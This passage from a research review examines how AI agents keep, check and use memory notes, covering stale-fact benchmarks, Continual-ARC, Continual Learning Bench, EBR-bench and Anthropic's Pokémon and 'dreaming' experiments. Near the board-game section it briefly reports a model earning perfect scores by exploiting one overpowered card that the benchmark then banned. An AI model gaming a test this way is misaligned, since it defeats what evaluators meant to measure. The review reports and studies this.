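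Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions from MemoryAgentBench, which gives a model a long list of numbered statements in which later ones replace earlier ones. Accuracy was 58% when memory kept every statement and 89% with TEPA. Simple overwriting also reached 89%, so it is enough when someone states the new fact directly. On questions that combine several facts, TEPA scored 4% and keeping every statement scored 8%. With the longest list, TEPA scored 0% and keeping every statement scored 35%.

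The method also depends on recognising that two entries concern the same thing. When the researchers gave the memory a wrong key 20% of the time, TEPA's score in the simulated reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. Many real changes are less direct. If a user moves to another city, a note about their usual gym goes out of date even though nobody has mentioned the gym. The benchmark *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such conflicts. Models often failed to recognise that one change should invalidate related memories, and they tended to accept questions that assumed the old state.

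### An old fact beside the new one

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much an old statement misleads a language model that can also see its replacement. They used 74 questions from MemoryAgentBench whose answers had changed. In one condition, the model saw the new statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the old statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. They told the model in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced older ones that conflicted with them.

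| Correct answers (%) | New statement only | New and old statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 87.8 |

In all 50 of the resulting errors, the model gave the old answer. Both models are small, and the larger one made far fewer errors, so a frontier model might make even fewer.

The old statements also had an advantage because they often matched what the models had learned in training. For instance, one old statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the new one named Thomas Kyd. Both models accepted Kyd when the context did not mention Beaumarchais, so training alone did not decide their answers. The old note may have mattered because it supported the trained answer. Xie and colleagues' models were similarly hard to correct when one passage supported what they had learned. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest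 separating the two causes by reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names.

### Whether agents copy examples and neglect rules

The agents in Xiong and colleagues' study copied their notes, while those in Zhao and colleagues' study hardly responded when their lessons changed. Agents may imitate concrete examples and neglect abstract rules, which would explain both findings. Xiong and colleagues stored only examples, and Zhao and colleagues also found that trajectories mattered more than lessons.

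The results in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) also fit this reading. Short trajectories helped most when they came only from successful attempts. On one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, abstract principles worked best when they were drawn only from failures. An agent that imitates trajectories should do badly with failed ones, but it can learn from a principle what went wrong.

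But none of these studies tests this interpretation properly. Xiong and colleagues didn't give their agents rules, so they can't tell whether rules would have had less influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* compares lessons with trajectories, but mostly by success rates, which don't show whether an agent followed a lesson or ignored it.

Experiments also provide direct evidence that agents follow rules, such as the wrong lesson in *Hippo* and Chen and colleagues' short wrong notes. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, GPT-5.5 wrote several skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, each in a useful and a wrong version. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of the tasks with no skills, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The gain from useful skills shows that it used the written rules. The small loss from wrong skills is weak evidence of how far it followed them, because it solved so few tasks without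 skills that its score had little room to fall.

A better explanation may be that agents follow a note when it recommends something specific that they would not have done anyway. A stored output always does this, while general advice such as "check the results carefully" rarely does. Chen and colleagues found that when the agent had no settled plan for a task, it adopted wrong notes 25 to 41 percentage points more often than helpful ones. The helpful notes often recommended what the agent would have done without them, so they had less to change. Bad notes can therefore seem more influential than good ones even if the agent gives both equal weight.

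Researchers could test this explanation by writing the same advice as a rule and as a worked example of equal length and specificity, with a correct and an incorrect version of each. They would record the agent's actions in all four cases.

### More attention to notes makes bad ones more harmful

Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for memory to be worse than none:

ξη > b

ξ is the chance that an outdated note reaches the context, η is the chance that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit from notes that are still correct. Anything that makes an agent heed its notes more will raise η, but it should raise b as well.

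To illustrate when following notes helps, suppose that following a correct note raises an agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points and following a wrong one lowers it by 30.

| Share of notes that are wrong | Agent follows half its notes | Agent follows all its notes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7.5 points | +15 points |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −2.5 points | −5 points |

When agents follow their notes more often, the benefit of helpful notes and the harm from bad ones both double. Chen and colleagues similarly found that more structured note formats increased both effects.

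Agents don't reliably recover once a wrong note has changed their course. When the note stayed in the context, Qwen agents returned to their original course in about 13% of runs and Gemma 4 agents in about 31%.

The table assumes that the agent treats correct and wrong notes alike. To avoid the trade-off, a developer has to remove wrong notes or help the agent tell them from correct ones.

### Filters, expiry dates and checks

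Filtering notes before storage has had mixed results. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, GPT-5.5 reviewed every new lesson, and the success rate on WebShop with stored lessons rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But the anti-persistence agent's success rate fell from 56% to 44% when it received the approved lessons. A lesson that passes review can still be worse than one written for the task at hand.

Notes can be deleted at a set age without a judge to assess them. GitHub (2026) deletes the notes of Copilot, its coding assistant, after 28 days, but has not published a comparison with other periods. Age is a poor guide to whether a note is still true. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated reversal, preferring recent entries did about as badly as keeping everything. On MemoryAgentBench, it scored 51%, compared with 58% for keeping everything, perhaps because many old facts were still correct. Deleting unused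 notes is safer. In most of Xiong and colleagues' tests, it lowered scores by less than two points, and it cut the health-records agent's memory from 1,881 cases to 379.

Checking a note against the current state addresses the problem more directly. GitHub stores each Copilot note with references to the lines of code that support it, and the agent reads those lines before using the note. If they contradict the note, the agent should save a corrected version. If they support it, the agent can save the note again, which renews its date. GitHub planted notes that contradicted the code and reports that agents consistently found and corrected them. These notes were easy to catch because their references pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In a separate trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. That trial tested the whole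 memory system, so it doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

A reference to a line records where the line is, but not what it contained when the agent wrote the note. In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) therefore store a fingerprint of the exact content behind each claim. They tested this on seven generated code projects, each with 96 behaviours that an agent had verified before an update. The agent had to decide which claims still held, which didn't, and which it could not settle because the update left out the new content. With Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, fingerprinted notes beat both prose notes and no notes in all seven projects. With the larger Sonnet, fingerprinted notes got perfect scores, but the other conditions also did too often for the comparison to be conclusive. The fingerprints cover individual values rather than whole files because a check by file would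 have cast doubt on about 88 of the 96 behaviours when the update affected only about 17.

An agent that can check only some of its notes may check the wrong ones. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), six models inherited notes that included three constraints, one of which might no longer apply. When the models could check only one note, they chose that constraint in 0.3% of cases. Supplying dates raised this rate by about 2 percentage points. Adding one rule about what to check raised it to 43.7%, and a rule containing all the necessary information raised it to nearly 100%.

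## Benchmarks in which the same tasks return

Checking and filtering notes is worthwhile only if the remaining notes make later work easier. To test this, several groups have built task sequences in which the same tasks, or tasks with the same hidden structure, recur. They compare each agent with its reset baseline, which is the same agent with its memory wiped before each task.

### Why researchers compare an agent with its own reset

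When tasks return, the agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need, and later has to use its notes without being asked directly for a stored fact. A stream of returning tasks also measures whether the agent's work gets better or cheaper, which is what a developer ultimately wants.

The agent's score could rise over the stream without any learning if the later tasks were easier. Later tasks can also be harder. Lenton and colleagues found that an agent with no memory used more of its budget on returning puzzles than on first encounters, by 3 percentage points with one model and 16 with another. An agent that learned a little on this stream could therefore seem to get worse. Comparing the agent with the reset baseline removes this problem because both runs contain the same tasks.

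The baseline can mislead if an agent does unusually badly with an empty memory. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, solved 31 of 100 new puzzles in a simple loop without tools, but only 18 in a full harness with its memory wiped. Notes that only helped it operate the harness would look like learning about the puzzles. Lenton and colleagues therefore publish each agent's total spending as well as its improvement over the memory-wiped baseline.

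### How Continual-ARC measures learning

Continual-ARC, released in November 2026, uses puzzles from ARC, a family of tests in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. The agent sees an input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, and has to produce the output grid. It can request up to eight demonstrations, each showing another input with its correct output, and make up to eight attempts. After a wrong attempt, it learns only that it was wrong. Each demonstration and each wrong attempt uses one unit of a 16-unit budget. If the agent never solves the puzzle, it is counted as having used all 16 units, however few demonstrations it requested.

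For w wrong answers and d demonstrations, the charge c and the percentage of the budget used u are:

c = w + d if the agent solves the puzzle, or 16 if it doesn't

u = 100 × c ÷ 16

U is the average of u over a set of puzzles. In the paper's example, an agent uses 4 units, or 25% of its budget, on a puzzle it solves and 100% on another it fails. On average, it uses 62.5% of its budget, and it solves 50% of the puzzles.

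The main stream has 25 puzzles, and each appears eight times, with a new input each time. About four puzzles are active at any moment, and each appears in short bursts with gaps between them. Half of the returns come within five instances of the puzzle's previous appearance, and the longest gap is 141 instances.

The share learned compares the agent's spending with that of its reset:

L = (U₀ − U) ÷ (U₀ − U*)

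Here U₀ is the reset's average spending, U is the agent's, and U* is what the agent would spend with a perfect memory. With a perfect memory, the agent would spend as much as the reset the first time it met each puzzle and nothing after that. L is 0 if memory doesn't help, 1 if it works perfectly, and negative if it does harm.

Suppose the reset uses 40% of its budget on average, on first visits and returns alike. One visit in eight is a first visit, so perfect memory would use 5%. If the agent uses 26%, it has saved 14 of the 35 points it could have saved, and L is 0.4. (These figures are invented.)

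After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One contains fresh instances of the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other contains puzzles the agent has never met. On each test they calculate the share saved:

S = (U₀ − U) ÷ U₀

Using less of the budget on familiar puzzles shows that the agent kept something specific, while using less on new ones shows that it got better at such puzzles in general. The share saved needs to be read alongside the budget used, because a cut from 2% to 1% of the budget gives a share of 0.5, while a cut from 100% to 90% gives only 0.1.

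### Little or no benefit with default settings

Lenton and colleagues tested three publicly available harnesses, prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw, with their own memory features switched on. The agents were told in their instructions that puzzles would return with new inputs and that each one would start a new conversation.

Two much simpler systems were built for comparison. One is a cache that saves every demonstration the agent buys and shows it again for free when the puzzle returns. The other, a program library, also has the model write a Python program for each puzzle, keeps the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it automatically the next time the puzzle appears.

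| Share saved on familiar puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| prime-agent, default instructions | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| prime-agent, expert guidance | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| prime-agent, notes by GLM, expert guidance for both models | 0.34 | Not applicable |
| Demonstration cache | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| prime-agent, trained weights | 0.57 | Not tested |

With default instructions, Qwen saved nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved nothing measurable in any of the three harnesses. GLM was the only model with a measurable saving, and it saved less than the cache, which learned no rules.

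The paper gives two figures for GLM's saving, 0.12 and 0.25. The first comes from a single run through the stream, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.27, so that result alone could be due to chance. The researchers then ran the same agent through the same stream twice more, starting with an empty memory each time, and it saved 0.29 and 0.37. Combining the three runs gives 0.25, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.33. The company serving GLM had changed its set-up after the first run, so for the combined figure the researchers compared each run with a reset from the same period.

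The intervals account for the choice of puzzles but not for differences in what an agent happens to write down on a particular run. The third run's 0.37 lies well outside the first run's interval. Most of the other harness results come from one run each, so small differences between them mean little.

### Where the benefit was lost

The researchers read the stored files to find out why the agents had saved so little. In prime-agent, GLM had written a rule in words for every puzzle. But the harness showed it only six entries per session and picked them before it had information about which puzzle was coming, so GLM saw the relevant rule on only 40 of 154 returns. A simple lookup by the puzzle's label would have avoided this retrieval failure.

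The length of the gaps between repeats does not seem to explain the loss. In another test, GLM attempted each puzzle eight times in a row and saved 0.26 on familiar puzzles at the end. When the order was fully random, with an average gap of about 21 instances, it saved 0.38.

With GPT-6 Luna in hermes-agent, the harness loaded skills the agent had written for itself on almost every return, but they contained general advice that did not reduce its spending. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026), a blog post on the paper's detailed results, adds that notes naming the puzzle came back on 46 of 175 returns. The agent solved 52% of those, compared with 81% of the rest. This doesn't prove that the notes did harm, because an agent may write more about the puzzles it finds hardest.

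The same model left almost nothing for later sessions in the other two harnesses. In prime-agent, an entry survived only if the agent marked it as global. The prompt included this rule, but the agent never marked an entry as global. In openclaw, no memory ever moved into long-term storage, and no earlier correct answer came back.

None of the three harnesses kept the demonstrations that the agent had obtained. With these harnesses, the agent obtained between 2.3 and 3.9 demonstrations per puzzle, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 with the cache. Similar scores therefore resulted from unsaved notes, uninformative notes and good notes that never reached the agent. A developer would have to fix each of these problems differently.

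### Telling the agent what to keep

As a remedy, Lenton and colleagues asked the agents after every puzzle to store anything that might help with that puzzle in future. GPT-6 Luna's saving rose to 0.42 in prime-agent. It was 0.18 in hermes-agent and 0.07 in openclaw, both of which could be due to chance. GLM's saving was 0.26, about the same as without the request, and Qwen's was 0.02.

Far more specific guidance worked much better. The researchers told the agents to write a Python program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, save it for that puzzle and reuse it when the puzzle returned. GLM's saving rose to 0.74, and GPT-6 Luna's was between 0.62 and 0.72 in the three harnesses. The stores could already hold useful notes, but by default the models and the harnesses' prompts had failed to get the right notes saved or retrieved.

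However, this guidance gives away much of the answer. It suits puzzles whose rules fit in a short program that the agent can test before storing. A customer-support agent recording how to handle an upset customer cannot test its note this way, and its developer may not know in advance what kind of note would help.

Guidance also mattered for the model reading the notes. In one set of runs, GLM played the stream and wrote notes, and Qwen then played using them. When neither model had expert guidance, Qwen saved only 0.06, even though GLM had left more than 100 notes and files. Qwen saved 0.01 when only GLM received the guidance and 0.34 when both models did. When Qwen had the guidance but had to write its own notes, it saved only 0.03. This small model therefore needed both good notes and instructions for using them to save much.

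### Notes compared with weight training

Notes hardly helped with puzzles the agents had never seen. A program that solves one puzzle doesn't solve another, so the program library saved only 0.03 with Qwen and 0.05 with GLM, and both savings could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the test many times with GLM in prime-agent to detect a small effect, and found a saving of about 0.08. Lenton and colleagues argue that notes could in principle have helped more, because the puzzles share building blocks that an agent could have identified and written down.

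They also trained Qwen during the stream with a method called DAgger. Qwen played in prime-agent, and GLM, which could read expert guidance, wrote its own reply for each situation Qwen reached. Between puzzles, the researchers trained a small set of weights added to Qwen to imitate those replies. Qwen then saved 0.57 on familiar puzzles and 0.29 on new ones.

Part of this gain came from learning to operate the harness, which had made Qwen worse at the start. On the 100 new puzzles, untrained Qwen solved 13 to 26 in prime-agent, depending on the run, and 22 to 33 with expert guidance in its prompt. After training it solved 47 to 52, well above the 31 it had solved without the harness. Training on the streams of two users, with 50 puzzles between them, raised the saving on new puzzles to 0.40. Doubling the number of users again, to four, did not raise it further.

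Training can be compared fairly directly with notes, because GLM was the teacher in both cases. When GLM wrote the notes with expert guidance, it solved 98% of the stream's puzzles, yet its notes gave Qwen no measurable help on new ones. The teaching was not equal, though, because in training GLM responded to every situation that Qwen got into, while the notes contained only what GLM chose to write about its own play. Two ways of training Qwen without a stronger teacher both failed. On familiar puzzles, the program library did at least as well as training, without changing any weights.

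Both methods can lose earlier knowledge. Lenton and colleagues cite work in which models trained on a sequence of tasks severely forgot the earlier ones. They cite *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) for the same problem in agents that learn through their harness while the tasks drift.

Most Continual-ARC runs used relatively small models on the easiest of its three puzzle sets, so stronger models may need less guidance. The paper's first author works for a company that builds agent systems, and the negative results concern other developers' harnesses. The researchers have released their code and run records, so those developers can check the results. They also disclose that some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load, which may have lowered its scores. The test is easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the agent always receives a label identifying the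 returning puzzle.

### Learning the quirks of a database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to office work. It has six sequences of problems, ranging from software engineering to sales forecasting and poker, with 301 problems in total according to Snorkel AI's page for the benchmark. No problem repeats exactly, but the problems within a sequence share some hidden structure that an agent can discover and reuse.

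In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column that records whether a purchase was verified is unhelpfully named "vrf". Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

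The researchers compare each system with the same system run without its history:

gain = (r₁ − r₀) ÷ (r_max − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward with experience, r₀ is the average without it, and r_max is the highest possible reward. If an agent scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. This gain is not comparable with a share learned of 0.25 in Continual-ARC. To earn the maximum reward, an agent may need to succeed before it has had any chance to learn, so even an agent with perfect memory might not reach a gain of 100%.

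The best system achieved a gain of 25.4%. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation in its context and no separate memory. The main comparisons between systems running on the same model were:

| Gain (%) | Whole conversation | Model keeps a notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | Claude Code 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0 20.2, Codex 14.6, ACE 8.6 |
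| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | Not tested |

The results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that the plain conversation outperforms dedicated memory systems. The conversation outperformed ACE, and it outperformed the notepad on two of the three models. The notepad was slightly ahead on Gemini, and Mem0 matched the conversation on GPT-5.4. ACE was the most expensive system, at about $63 per run compared with $18 for the conversation.

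The short sequences also favour the plain conversation. Each contains only tens of problems, so an agent can keep most or all of the history in view. After months of work, it would have to discard or summarise most of that history. The result therefore suggests that writing notes loses useful information, as in the experiments with repeated rewriting, but it doesn't provide an alternative to notes for long-term use.

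Overall gains also may not show when an agent learns. Asawa and colleagues separated the gain on the first problem after a change in the environment, when the agent has only older experience to draw on, from the gain on later problems, when it has had feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best on the first measure but adapted less well afterwards. Claude Code and Sonnet with the whole conversation adapted quickly. ACE and GPT-5.4 with the whole conversation showed almost no gain immediately after a change, so nearly all their benefit came from recent, similar problems. Asawa and colleagues also saw agents keep early false beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

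According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the AgentCL benchmark, by Shu and colleagues, uses controlled streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test memory and whether agents can combine knowledge from different tasks. That paper's own tasks are machine-learning research projects in which an agent forms hypotheses, runs code and selects a solution on a fixed budget. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives every system the same sequence of office tasks and keeps its weights frozen. It concludes that learning over time remains a key challenge for current harnesses.

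### Anthropic's test of newer models

Anthropic ran the database task on several generations of its models and published the results in November in *The components of agent memory* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes the set-up in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). Each question began a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. After each attempt, the model was given the correct answer and could write a note for later.

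To write a useful note here after a wrong answer, the model has to record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess and turn the result into a rule. Sonnet 4.6 got as far as guessing, and left untested ideas scattered across files. Opus 4.7 put its notes into one document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections when it was wrong. Opus 5 was the first to complete all the steps. Most of its entries gave a rule, how it knew the rule was right, earlier answers and pitfalls.

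The newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also completed the steps, but they scored only about as well with memory as Opus 5 did. They had scored slightly higher than Opus 5 without memory, so memory helped them, if anything, slightly less. A developer who looked only at the final scores would miss this difference.

Agents also didn't always read their notes. Without being told to, Sonnet 5 read its memory before answering nine times out of ten, while Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its memory files first and to test its hypotheses explicitly, its score nearly doubled. Because the instruction covered both habits, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading. But it does show that an agent can lose much of the potential value of its notes because of habits that a sentence in the prompt can change.

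Stronger models needed less direction. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 benefited from a memory folder just from knowing they had one. When Anthropic added a rule to record only failures, both lost most of that benefit. A likely reason is that a successful query also contains information, such as which table holds the prices, and an agent that doesn't write it down has to find it again. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the agent also succeeded less often when it kept only hints drawn from its mistakes.

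The results of Continual-ARC and this experiment do not necessarily conflict. The detailed guidance that helped in Continual-ARC described what a useful note for those puzzles would contain, while the strict rule about failures that did harm in this experiment excluded useful notes. The models also differed in strength, and Anthropic was testing its own products on one type of task, so neither result settles how much direction a frontier model needs elsewhere.

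### Practising a board game

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests learning on a longer task in its benchmark EBR-bench. Agents repeatedly play the first five days of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. There are 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced player two to four hours. The agents can keep notes on earlier playthroughs and know that only the last ones count.

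Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported at the launch in July that models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all stayed far below an expert's score of about 20. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but did so from the start.

Even after all that practice, the agents still took far more damage than an expert would. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, random play takes 3.5, and both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1. The agents also explored too little. Players choose their own decks, which fall into 32 broad types, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs.

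Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide, which recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to take, had a larger effect. As in the experiments with altered notes, the agents seem to have found specific instructions easier to use than broad advice, though the later guide may also have contained better strategy.

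These results are now out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models now score above the median human participant on average and occasionally match the best one. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch has since banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning the game was supposed to test.

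A high score could still come from general ability rather than practice. To separate the two, Epoch AI also runs each model for two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the better of the last two results in a longer run minus the better result from this short run. In July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from ten playthroughs in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three.

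The models have therefore begun to learn from practice, but how much of the gain comes from their notes is harder to determine. The harness also summarises the conversation whenever it gets too long, which carries information forward. Changing the length that triggers a summary shifted some models' scores by one to three objectives, about as much as most of the learning scores. The short runs also allow notes and summaries, so the comparison measures the benefit of more practice, not of memory alone. Extending the practice to 18 playthroughs made little difference.

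Generality Labs, an outside auditor that Epoch hired, found in July that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes at regular intervals. Epoch declined because it thinks the benchmark should partly measure whether agents can revise their notes without being told to. Epoch reports that more capable models have since taken better notes and achieved higher learning scores.

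## Observations of agents over long runs

The board-game agents kept disorganised notes even though better ones might have raised their scores. Longer runs show how notes build up over thousands of steps when nobody tells the agent exactly what to record. An observer can open the agent's folder at any point and trace a mistaken note to the actions it led to.

Long agent runs rarely have a reset baseline, and most were done only once. People also tend to write up the runs that went memorably wrong, so the accounts can show that a failure happens, and often how, but not how common it is.

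The published accounts repeatedly describe four failures: agents leave notes unread, record guesses as facts, collect more notes than they can search, and disregard correct notes. Anthropic's database test already showed the first failure in Sonnet 4.6, and the other three are easier to see in long runs.

### What two models wrote down while playing Pokémon

In the video game *Pokémon Red*, the player explores a large map, trains creatures and wins up to eight badges. In November 2026, Anthropic compared the notes of two of its models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the much newer Claude Fable 5. Each had a memory folder that it could read and edit. 机器之心 reports the numbers of files and badges, and InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) adds the total length of the notes:

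| After about 10,000 steps | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Badges | 1 | 4 |
| Files | 413 | 9, plus a top-level file |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Characters | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |

Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything, with a separate file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met. These records kept going out of date as the game changed. The model spent more and more of its effort going through its notes instead of playing. At around 10,000 steps, it began its fourth set of "master" folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and did nothing in the game.

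Fable 5 mainly recorded information that the game would not show it again. The screen displays the player's money and position, so a note of either would be redundant and soon be out of date. A plan or a tested strategy is lost unless the model writes it down. Fable 5's top-level file held its current goals, plans for coming battles and its own rules for using the memory. One folder held directions for getting around, and the other held lessons about how the game works.

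Even these tidy notes included at least one doubtful lesson. Fable 5 threw seven balls in a row at a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, and failed each time. It then changed the timing of its button presses, caught the Magikarp, and wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. But catching depends partly on luck, so one success after seven failures is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

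The comparison doesn't show how much of Fable 5's lead came from its notes, because the models differ in many ways besides memory. The essay *on getting unstuck*, about how Claude eventually completed the game, attributes the progress to better tools and gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision. Fable 5 may also remember published guides. The blog post *The Brave Wanderer* reports that when Fable 5 played *FireRed*, a remake of the same game, it wrote down the item "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game had shown it. A useful note may therefore come from an agent's training rather than from the run.

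Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game. This fits the idea that fewer notes work better, but Opus 5.5 is also a stronger model. A fairer test would have the same model continue from each set of notes, much as Lenton and colleagues had Qwen play with notes written by GLM.

### A wrong landmark at Mt. Moon

A single false note can stop an agent's progress. In Pokémon, the player has to pass through Mt. Moon to reach Cerulean City. Mt. Moon is a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance are a Pokémon Center, where the player can heal the team, and a one-way ledge that drops back down to the earlier route.

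In one of Anthropic's runs, Claude used the Pokémon Center as a landmark, and things went wrong as follows:

1. Claude wrote in its notes that the Center was on the east side of the mountain.
2. On leaving the Center, it therefore believed that it had already crossed Mt. Moon, and it marked the mountain as finished.
3. A few steps later, it dropped down the ledge and landed on the earlier route.
4. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop. Claude concluded that it had walked too far west and had been on the correct side of the mountain all along.
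5. It ended up back on the earlier route three times in total. After the third, it wrote that it should stop rather than keep going in circles.
6. An automatic reply told it to continue. It retreated to Pewter City, the town before the mountain, to heal and restock, and had still not reached Cerulean City when the run ended.

Claude read its notes here and acted on them. The first fall gave it a reason to doubt the landmark, but it blamed its own walking and left the false note in place, so its next attempt started from the same mistake.

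Anthropic ran a process called dreaming on the memory folder containing the error. Between sessions, a model compares the notes with the full record of what happened, corrects mistakes and reorganises what remains. Claude found that the record contradicted the note about the Center and rewrote its notes. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City.

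This resembles an altered-note experiment with one run for each version of the note. It shows that the session record contained enough information to expose the error and that Claude could find it. It is weaker evidence that the correction caused the success. If an agent got through the mountain half the time regardless of its notes, the run with corrected notes would succeed and the other would fail in a quarter of such pairs. Luck is a less likely explanation here than that figure suggests, because Claude's stated reasons for walking away from the cave matched the false note. But dreaming may also have changed other notes that mattered.

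The case also can't show how reliable dreaming is, because Anthropic applied it to notes that contained a known error. A full test would include folders with correct notes and count how many the process damaged, since a model can make its own work worse by reviewing it. It would also restart the game several times from the same point with each set of notes.

### What else offline review can do

Dreaming gives an agent access to the session record and time set aside to check it, both of which it may lack while playing. The Mt. Moon case doesn't show which of these helped Claude find its error. Claude might have found it during the game if it had searched the record after its first fall.

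In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) argues for giving agents access to their own event logs. He reports that agents searching these logs matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major benchmarks, and that dreaming gave no further benefit when the model was strong. His company, Hatchery, makes software for agents, so he has an interest in the result.

By contrast, the pseudonymous developer theahura (2026), who also sells tools for agents, reports in *Agentics* that logs gave no benefit and possibly did some harm, after months of comparing coding agents with and without search over past sessions. But these agents already had detailed documentation and descriptions of every earlier change to the code. They had written down what seemed important, so searching the transcripts mostly returned information that was already there or that they had chosen to leave out. A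 log may be far more useful to an agent in an undocumented game.

Anthropic also used dreaming to organise documents. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 built a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal files of a software company. They then answered 25 questions about the files. Their answers met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone, 48% with the wiki alone and 61% with both. Using both also took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The wiki therefore worked best as a guide to the original files, though the tokens saved per question have to be weighed against the 128 sessions needed to build it.

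Reviewing material offline can also introduce errors. In a test with contracts for a company acquisition, several agents wrote to one shared table of terms at the same time. They overwrote one another's entries and left out terms, and a briefing based on the wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then reviewed the failure and changed the instructions so that a single agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word, and coverage improved. In another test, the wiki grew to 203 KB from 115 KB of original documents, so an agent would have had more to read than before.

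### Rules that an agent can run

An agent that writes its rules as programs can also check them against the record during a task. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) follows beliefs through an agent's files to see how this works. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games played on a grid of coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does and how to win. Each game has several levels, and a rule that works on one can fail on the next.

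The researchers' first agent kept its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106 through repeated consolidation. It also guessed that a bar on the screen showed a limit on movement, filed the guess under the heading "CONFIRMED MECHANICS", and from then on treated the limit as a fact. Success also misled it in one game, where it cleared the first level with a theory about pushable boxes, then relied on that theory on the second level and failed.

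For the later runs, the agent kept some plain-text notes but put the rest of its memory into Python scripts. The harness saved every action and the resulting grid in a log, which the agent had to write scripts to read. If a script predicts how the grid will change, the agent can run it on past moves and check its predictions against the log, which it can't do with a sentence under a heading such as "CONFIRMED MECHANICS".

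Wu and colleagues traced seven runs, one on Opus 4.7, three on Opus 5 and three on a small Qwen model. The agents wrote 2,319 scripts before a change of level. They never reused 74% of them in any form and rewrote another 23%. In one rewrite, the agent kept five functions that described the rules of the game and replaced four that described the old level's layout. Throwing scripts away did little harm because the evidence stayed in the log, so the agent could work out a rule again if it needed to.

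Writing memory as code didn't stop agents from carrying old facts into new situations. In one game, the direction of a control reversed on level 5 and again on level 6. In all three Opus 5 runs, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5. In two of them, it then rewrote its script so that it had to supply the direction each time. On level 6, it tried both values and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent only corrected the stored value, so it carried the wrong direction into level 6.

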